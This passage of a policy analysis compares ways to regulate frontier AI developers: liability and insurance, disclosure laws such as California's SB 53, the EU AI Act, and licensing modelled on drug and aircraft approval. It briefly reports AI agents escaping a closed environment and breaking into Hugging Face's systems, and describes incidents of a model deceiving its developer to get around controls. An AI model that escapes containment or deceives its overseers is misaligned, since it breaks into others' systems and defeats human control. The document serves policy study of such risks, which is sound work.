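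Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that insurers have a mixed record in other industries. They have audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. They have also underpriced risks to win business, and some have helped customers avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. Trout, who works for a company that offers AI insurance, wants cover to be compulsory only for catastrophic risks and provided by a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He would forbid developers to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

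Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says insurers are retreating from AI cover, but also that nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, a standard defence against hackers. Meanwhile, start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo are competing to help insurers price AI risks, according to a post on the Institute for Law & AI's blog. These start-ups depend on liability law, since a company that nobody can sue has little reason to buy cover against lawsuits. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), published by the institute but not representing its views, warn that insurance probably will not work without liability.

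If developers cannot operate without insurance, the insurer decides who may train or release a model. Weil welcomes the insurer as a more cautious decision-maker, but this is a form of licensing by a private company. If several insurers compete, a developer refused by one can go to another, and the most lenient may win the business. A single mutual insurer would avoid that problem, but a new developer would then need permission from a body that its competitors own.

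### Claims against owners and directors

Lawmakers could instead let victims claim from the people and companies behind a developer. Shavell explains that this works best when the party they claim from has money and some control over the risk, as an employer has over an employee. If shareholders had to pay in proportion to their stakes and a disaster left $950 billion in damages unpaid, a shareholder with 27 per cent, roughly Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, would owe $256.5 billion. An investor facing that liability would have good reason to ask about safety before buying shares.

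Eucken's distinction between small shareholders and those who control a company would protect pension savers. But companies could respond by dividing stakes among investors who each lack control, or by holding them through subsidiaries with few assets. Unlimited liability would also make it harder for new developers to raise money, which might leave only companies rich enough to finance themselves.

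Ramakrishnan suggests making directors and senior managers personally liable if a developer causes a catastrophe without having hired independent evaluators. The directors and managers could never pay for all the damage, but they would lose their personal wealth. The condition is precise enough for them to know how to avoid liability. The proposal therefore works much like a rule that requires evaluations, except that the penalty applies only after a catastrophe.

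### American cases and statutes

So far, American lawsuits about injuries from AI models have mostly concerned people who talked to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. At that stage, the judge also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and four others, so her case produced no final ruling.

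The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who also killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. In a case filed that December, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusions about his mother before he killed her. These claims are unproven, but they show how negligence suits can bring a developer's internal decisions into the open. Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that harm to a company's reputation deters it more than having to pay damages.

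Ramakrishnan also identifies gaps in the law. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, the customer may have no negligence claim, since American courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss. Victims of emotional distress face similar limits. He would extend the developer's duty to AI behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide.

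California passed several relevant laws in 2025. AB 316 stops a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, relies on reporting rather than liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million and drops the liability focus of an earlier bill, which the governor had vetoed. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability principles.

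### The new European rules

The EU has gone further on product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A company is liable for a defective product even if it was careful, and it cannot exclude this liability by contract.

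Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These presumptions help victims, who know less about the product than its developer does. A developer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for capabilities that appear unexpectedly.

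Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and lost personal data. A hospital could not use it to recover the cost of a cyberattack. The old rules let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical products at €70 million or more, but the directive removes that option. It doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so they may still be unable to pay for the largest harms.

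Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so if a state misses the deadline, its courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a developer's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission abandoned it in 2025, and according to Tech Policy Press the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system, or a company that loses money because of such a system, must therefore rely on national liability rules, which differ across the EU's 27 countries.

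## Disclosure rules for frontier developers

A victim who sues an AI developer has to find out what the company knew about its model and what it did about the danger. Disclosure rules make developers put some of this on record before any harm occurs. A developer can release a model on the day it publishes the documents, without any official's approval.

### What publication can do without approval

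The United States has tried both approaches to regulating the sale of company shares. In 1911 Kansas made sellers obtain the approval of a state commissioner, who could refuse an investment he considered unsound, and many other states passed similar laws. Congress instead required disclosure in the Securities Act of 1933, under which a company may sell shares in a hopeless business if it tells investors the truth about it, and they can sue if it doesn't. The state laws survived, and in 1980 Massachusetts officials kept small investors out of Apple's first public share sale because they considered the shares too risky.

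Information about AI models has several uses. A hospital choosing between two models can compare their test results, and an investor can ask whether a developer is taking risks that could ruin it. A court can treat a test that other developers publish as evidence of what reasonable care involves. Legislators can learn which tests exist and what the tests find, which helps them write a better rule later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this last use as central to California's law, which collects information for future policy instead of restricting what models can do.

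Customers mostly act on risks to themselves, so when the harm falls on strangers, disclosure has to depend on other people to act. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, under a law that sets no limit on the amounts. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, perhaps because neighbours, journalists and investors could see which factories released the most. But the companies supplied the numbers themselves. When Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors in 2006, the readings did not always show the large reductions companies had reported for lead and nitric acid.

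A disclosure law can also make a developer's promise to hold back dangerous models more believable. Once the developer has paid to train a model, it has a reason to break the promise, so outsiders may doubt it. A statute that requires the developer to publish the promise and sets penalties for breaking it gives the developer a reason to keep it.

### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that threshold. If the developer and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier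 developer and has further duties.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed every year, with material changes published within 30 days | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Everyone, apart from redactions |
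| Summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | State officials |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials |

Smaller developers need only give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company in their transparency reports. Large developers also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. It must also involve the model helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime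 without human supervision, or escaping control.

The most important document is the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards for such a model and the security of unreleased models, but the developer decides what to write about each. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted when it considered the bill that SB 53 prescribes no standard and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer must comply with its own framework.

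This arrangement uses what developers know about their models, but it also rewards vague promises. Suppose developer A promises not to release a model if more than 5 per cent of novices in a trial can use it to make a known pathogen. Developer B promises "appropriate safeguards". Both run the trial, see 8 per cent of the novices succeed and release their models anyway. A has broken the law and B probably has not, although they did the same thing. A could also raise its limit to 10 per cent before the release. It would have to publish the change and a justification, but the 30-day deadline might let it do so after the release.

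Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53 relies on employees to report what the documents leave out. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

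SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed this group. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role can still use California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. That law may not help her if the danger she reports is legal, and under SB 53 a developer can legally take many risks if its own framework allows them.

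Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. For the smallest company in that group, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer with a proven violation might lose more money from customers leaving, or from a negligence case that uses the violation as evidence, than from fines.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions of which developers the law covers, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply, which is close to Hayek's test of a good law.

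### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then brought the act closer to California's SB 53. Developers will now send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead of the attorney general (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The office can also make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It could make the duties more exact without a new statute, so the act leaves more to officials than SB 53 does.

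In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table draws mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three states use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and require a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

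| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for other incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

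Law firms disagree about New York's penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a limit of $1 million per violation and omits the higher amount for repeat violations.

OpenAI supports the three laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law, which helps explain OpenAI's support. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. They resemble the trade associations that Böhm accused of writing German sales law to suit themselves, except that each AI developer writes terms only for itself and cannot impose them on customers or competitors.

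Congress could still restrict state laws. According to FPF, the federal draft bill of June 2026 contains a clause that would do so for three years.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. The cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in about three days. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. The Digital Markets Act combines numerical thresholds and official judgement in much the same way.

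Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes these broad standards more specific. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

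A signatory must define risk levels and decide in advance which it will accept. It must examine at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation of people. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model, and does not have to wait for an answer. It publishes summaries only where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

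European officials can read details that a Californian developer would redact, but customers, investors and researchers may learn less than they do in California. That makes the European system depend more on the skill and independence of one office, because outsiders may never notice if it accepts a vague framework.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines apply whether or not an incident causes 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

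On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

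The Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal is close to the power to refuse a licence, but it is used after release. It works when customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, but it cannot recall copies that the developer has let people download.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal to simplify EU digital law, left in place the Act's main duties for models with systemic risk. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and gave the AI Office more authority over applications that a company builds on its own model.

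### What the first year showed

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. California therefore lets developers design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and has public bodies check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues for starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

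SB 53's definition of an incident failed an early test. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026). But California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

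This outcome is unsurprising under the statute, which recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, one after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and the other after the developer loses control of the model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no victim, but the model must deceive its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent can break into another company's computers without causing any of these four kinds of incident.

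SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have covered the breach. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said after the breach that Newsom should have accepted it. A broader definition would bring in more false alarms. But reading an unnecessary report takes a state office little effort and missing a warning could lead to serious harm, which is also why airlines report near misses.

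Outsiders could examine what developers published in 2026 but almost nothing of what they sent to the state. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. The state's annual incident reports will not start until January 2027 and will contain anonymised, combined information. Readers will learn roughly how many incidents the state reviewed, but perhaps not which companies had them.

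The published documents have limits too. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still had to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be. Until it does, a developer has little reason to be the first to make an exact promise.

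Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, warned that enforcement would be weak. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group adds that in two years all three leading companies had retreated from safety promises or found ways around them. Publication helped expose these retreats, since anyone can compare an old framework with a new one, but it did not prevent them.

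### Judging whether a framework is good enough

The same group argues that no existing law requires developers to take precautions adequate to the risks. This is true of the three state laws but too sweeping for Europe, where developers must mitigate systemic risk and the Commission can find that they have not done enough. To make that finding, an official has to judge whether a 5 per cent success rate among novices is acceptable, whether the trial was realistic and whether the safeguards will hold. Two competent officials may disagree on these questions.

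The Illinois audit avoids most of this. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks. A developer that promised little can therefore pass easily, as developer B would. The auditor still uses some judgement in deciding whether the developer complied "substantially" and in assessing its internal controls, including whether the managers in charge of safety have real authority.

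She may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to copy them. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and her fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it.

Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, since financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and many AI specialists lack audit experience or independence. Developers also choose their own auditors and can replace them the next year. Because the industry has so few clients, an auditor who loses one may lose much of her income, which could pressure her to report favourably even if her fee does not depend on her findings.

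An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence matters. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. A state could use random assignment and central payment for AI audits too, though repeating a safety evaluation is much harder than repeating a pollution measurement.

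California has started to build a supply of auditors. It recently adopted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which establishes a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

### Auditors inside the companies

In November 2026 California published recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards and that outsiders test models throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could also order a shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

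Common baseline standards would be closer to Eucken's idea of a framework than SB 53 is, because every developer would have to meet the same published requirements. Developers would also no longer benefit from making vague promises. But it is hard to decide what the standards should require. The state may miss new dangers if it copies the leading developers' current tests, while broad standards would leave auditors to decide what they mean.

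A bill, the Assure Act, followed on 7 December. It would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also let state officials stop a model's training in an emergency, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

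Auditors stationed inside a company could examine models that annual auditors would miss, since a developer may train and replace a model between two visits. They could also see unreleased models that the company uses internally, which SB 53 covers only through the developer's own summaries. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their view of what is safe. American bank supervisors, who have long kept examiners in the offices of the largest banks, face the same risk. Rotating the auditors would help, but some of what they had learned about the company would be lost.

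The power to stop training would move California from requiring disclosure to directly controlling a particular project. Officials' discretion would depend on how the law defined an emergency. If the law listed the findings that justify a halt, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, a developer would know what to prevent and a court could check the order. But the list would miss dangers nobody had thought of, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to let officials act on those too.

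## Licensing and how case-by-case approval works

Under a licensing law, a developer has to wait for an official to approve a release, so the release is blocked if nobody decides, whereas under a disclosure law the state has to act if it objects.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a licence to release a frontier model and possibly also to develop one. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a complete procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft.

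### From application to withdrawal

In Salvador's design, a company needs permission before it trains any model with more than a set amount of computation. The company files a description of the model, a training timetable, a forecast of how the model's capabilities will develop, and proof of its safety and security measures. If the regulator is satisfied, it authorises and monitors the training.

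During training, the regulator and the company write the "certification basis", a list of requirements the model must meet before release. The regulator sets the requirements, and the company proposes an experiment to test each one. For example, the regulator might require that the model give novices no more help in making a known pathogen than a search engine does. The company could then propose a trial in which 50 volunteers work with the model and 50 with the search engine.

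After training, the company runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results and checks them against the list. A model that passes receives a deployment card stating how the company may release it, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

Anderljung and colleagues describe decisions that range from unrestricted release to no release, with release under extra safeguards in between. A regulator might let a company offer a model through its own servers but not for download. Anderljung and colleagues also propose repeating the risk assessment if someone discovers an important new capability after release. The regulator could then tighten the conditions or withdraw the licence.

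Most of the official's discretion lies in writing the list. The FAA can take much of its list for a new aircraft from published standards for wings, engines and seats. It adds special conditions only where a design has features the standards do not cover. For a frontier model, nearly every requirement would be a special condition. Salvador counts both the list and the experiments among the main obstacles to his scheme.

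He also doubts that computation is a good enough trigger for licensing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Representative Trahan, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year, then two years later a developer could match a model at that threshold with a quarter of the computation, and would not need a licence. The threshold would also cover large models that are harmless.

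### Licences for developers, training and releases

| What needs a licence | What officials examine | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Management, security and safety procedures | One decision covers many models | A well-run company can still build a dangerous model |
| A training run | Plans, forecasts and security | Officials can act before a dangerous model exists | Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet |
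| A release | The finished model | Officials can test the real thing | The company may already be using the model, or thieves may have taken it |

Banks need a licence of the first kind. It causes little delay, because a bank does not need fresh approval for each new account it offers. But withdrawing a developer's licence would cut off all its customers at once, so a regulator might tolerate much bad conduct first.

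A refusal before training avoids the problem of time inconsistency, since the developer has not yet spent the money, but the official has to rely on a forecast. A release licence allows a better-informed decision, but a developer could easily avoid it by keeping its best model private and using it to write software or do AI research. Salvador lists unauthorised use inside the company as a major challenge and would require approval both before training and before release.

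### Kaplow on rules and standards

An official who grants licences can apply detailed rules or a broad standard such as "acceptably safe". The law professor Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers who write a detailed rule work out what the law requires once, in advance. Under a standard, officials work it out for each case, and companies also spend money predicting what the officials will decide. A rule is therefore cheaper when the law covers many similar cases, and a standard when cases are few or unlike one another.

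Suppose a detailed rule for frontier models costs $20 million to research and write, and $1 million to apply to each model. A broad standard costs $2 million to write and $4 million to apply to each model. For six models, each approach costs $26 million in total. For 30 models, the rule costs $50 million and the standard $122 million.

The saving from a rule depends on how many models it covers before it is out of date. Frontier developers together release more than six models a year, which would favour a rule that lasted a year. But if the industry releases 24 models a year and lawmakers have to rewrite the rule every three months, each version covers only six, and the saving disappears.

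Kaplow also noted that a standard becomes more like a rule as decisions accumulate. If the regulator accepts a certain trial as sufficient evidence about pathogens, the next applicant can copy that trial. This works only if the regulator publishes its decisions, and developers may object that they contain trade secrets.

### What a review stops and what it holds up

Kaplow's comparison covers the cost of deciding, but licensing decisions can also be wrong. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, two of them dangerous, and a review stops 80 per cent of the dangerous models but wrongly holds 10 per cent of the safe ones. On average, it stops 1.6 dangerous releases and wrongly holds 9.8 safe ones. Leaving aside administrative costs, the review is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about six times as much damage as a wrongful hold (9.8 / 1.6 ≈ 6.1).

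The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases held | How many times worse a dangerous release must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 1.6 | 9.8 | 6 |
| The review stops only 20 per cent of dangerous models | 0.4 | 9.8 | 25 |
| Only 2 models in 1,000 are dangerous | 0.16 | 9.98 | 62 |
| The review wrongly holds only 1 per cent of safe models | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.6 |

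If each wrongful hold costs society $300 million in delayed benefits, a dangerous release has to cost more than about $1.8 billion for review to be worthwhile in the original case. Reviews that cost $10 million each would raise this threshold to about $2.5 billion. Poor legal advice from a chatbot would not cost that much, but an epidemic would cost far more. For models that might cause a catastrophe, review is worthwhile even under the assumptions in the least favourable row of the table.

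The example also shows why a sensible regulator might look incompetent. Of the 11.4 models it holds back, 9.8, or 86 per cent, are safe, so developers could truthfully complain that most of its decisions to hold a model back are wrong.

But the example compares review with no check at all. Suppose a published test, applied without judgement, stops 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly holds 5 per cent of safe ones. It would then stop 1.2 dangerous releases and hold 4.9 safe ones. Replacing the test with the review would stop another 0.4 dangerous releases but wrongly hold another 4.9 safe ones. The review is therefore better than the test only if a dangerous release is more than about 12 times as bad as a wrongful hold. The argument for case-by-case review is strongest when the possible harm is enormous, the models differ greatly, and the examiner notices dangers that the test misses.

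### Evidence from drug approval

American drug approval began after a company sold a liquid form of an infection medicine in 1937, having tested only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and Salvador puts the deaths at more than 100. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and made companies prove in clinical trials that new drugs worked.

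The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effects of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He estimated that the earlier rate would have continued without the law. He also looked for evidence that the law had helped patients. If doctors had often prescribed useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned from experience, and fallen less under the new law. He found little sign of this pattern. He concluded that the law harmed patients overall, about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines would have.

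Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged his method in 1975, including his use of sales to judge whether drugs worked. An official review of medicines introduced between 1938 and 1962 gives some support to this criticism. Reviewers rated 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for years.

The fall in new drugs also had other causes. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, the American law halved the productivity of research. Britain introduced a milder review in the 1960s, so the effect of regulation may have been larger. Peltzman probably exaggerated the harm the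 law did, but his critics did not show that it was small.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA acts largely to protect its reputation. Newspapers report it when an approved drug kills people, but few people notice patients who die because a good drug arrives late, unless patients organise, as people with AIDS did in the 1980s. Officials therefore worry more about approving a dangerous drug than about delaying a good one. Carpenter also sees a benefit in the FDA's reputation for strictness, which made companies run better trials and so gave doctors a reason to trust new medicines.

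An AI licensing authority would probably develop the same caution. Whether that would be bad depends on the danger. Peltzman assumed that doctors would eventually find out which drugs worked. The people who bore the risk were mostly patients who hoped to benefit. Neither would be true of a model that helped cause an epidemic.

### Evidence from the Boeing 737 MAX

Salvador calls aircraft certification remarkably successful. When he wrote in 2024, American commercial aviation had suffered two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. His figure also excludes 346 people who died abroad in an aircraft type the FAA had certified.

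The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically but relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019.

In 2020 a House committee described how the FAA came to approve the design. The agency had long authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. About 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during testing, but important FAA officials did not know about the change. The FAA also agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

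After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

The FAA depended on Boeing's knowledge of the aircraft, but it also failed to suspend its approval when it had an alarming prediction, a step that required no special knowledge of aircraft design. Airlines were flying hundreds of these aircraft by then, so suspension would have been far more disruptive than refusing approval at the start. A regulator that wanted to withdraw a popular AI model would face the same pressure.

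The FAA reviewed the 737 MAX as a change to the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. Boeing wanted the changes to look small, partly so that airlines would not have to give their pilots expensive simulator training. An AI developer would likewise have a reason to call a new model an update. A licensing law therefore has to state how much a model may change before the developer needs a new approval. The amount of extra training is a poor measure of that change, because the same amount can fix a model's grammar or teach it chemistry.

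### Capture, newcomers and missing expertise

An authority that decides which companies may sell can grant them something valuable. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often seek regulation for this reason, above all to keep out newcomers. American road haulage fits his theory. From 1935, a new haulier had to convince a federal commission that the public needed its service, and existing hauliers could object. Permits became so scarce that companies paid large sums for them. Congress relaxed the requirement in 1980, and the number of hauliers more than doubled over the next ten years.

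That was a test of demand, which Eucken condemned, and it let competitors object openly that the market was full. A safety licence gives them no such right. Faster approval for large companies is not always evidence of capture either. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) presents a mathematical model of an honest regulator that learns from experience. The regulator approves familiar companies sooner because it has seen their earlier work, and the first drug for a disease sooner because patients have nothing else. Newcomers are still at a disadvantage, so an honest regulator is not enough to keep the market open.

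For a newcomer, delay can matter more than fees. An application that costs $20 million adds 2 per cent to the cost of a model that costs $1 billion to train. But if the review takes four months, a newcomer that spends $100 million a month on staff and chips and has nothing to sell yet loses $400 million, while an established developer continues to sell its previous model. The regulator could reduce this loss by reviewing newcomers first, or by exempting models that are clearly less capable than those already on sale.

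*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and colleagues, questions whether governments have the technical staff to run a licensing scheme and whether anyone has tests reliable enough to base one on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. The paper argues that a requirement to pass government checks will be effective only if CAISI has enough people and tools to keep up with every release.

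Part of the reply, given in the same paper, is that the government could assess the models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. The FDA, by contrast, deals with hundreds of companies. Congress could fund the assessments by charging applicants, as it has for drugs since 1992, although an agency that depends on fees has a reason to please the companies that pay them.

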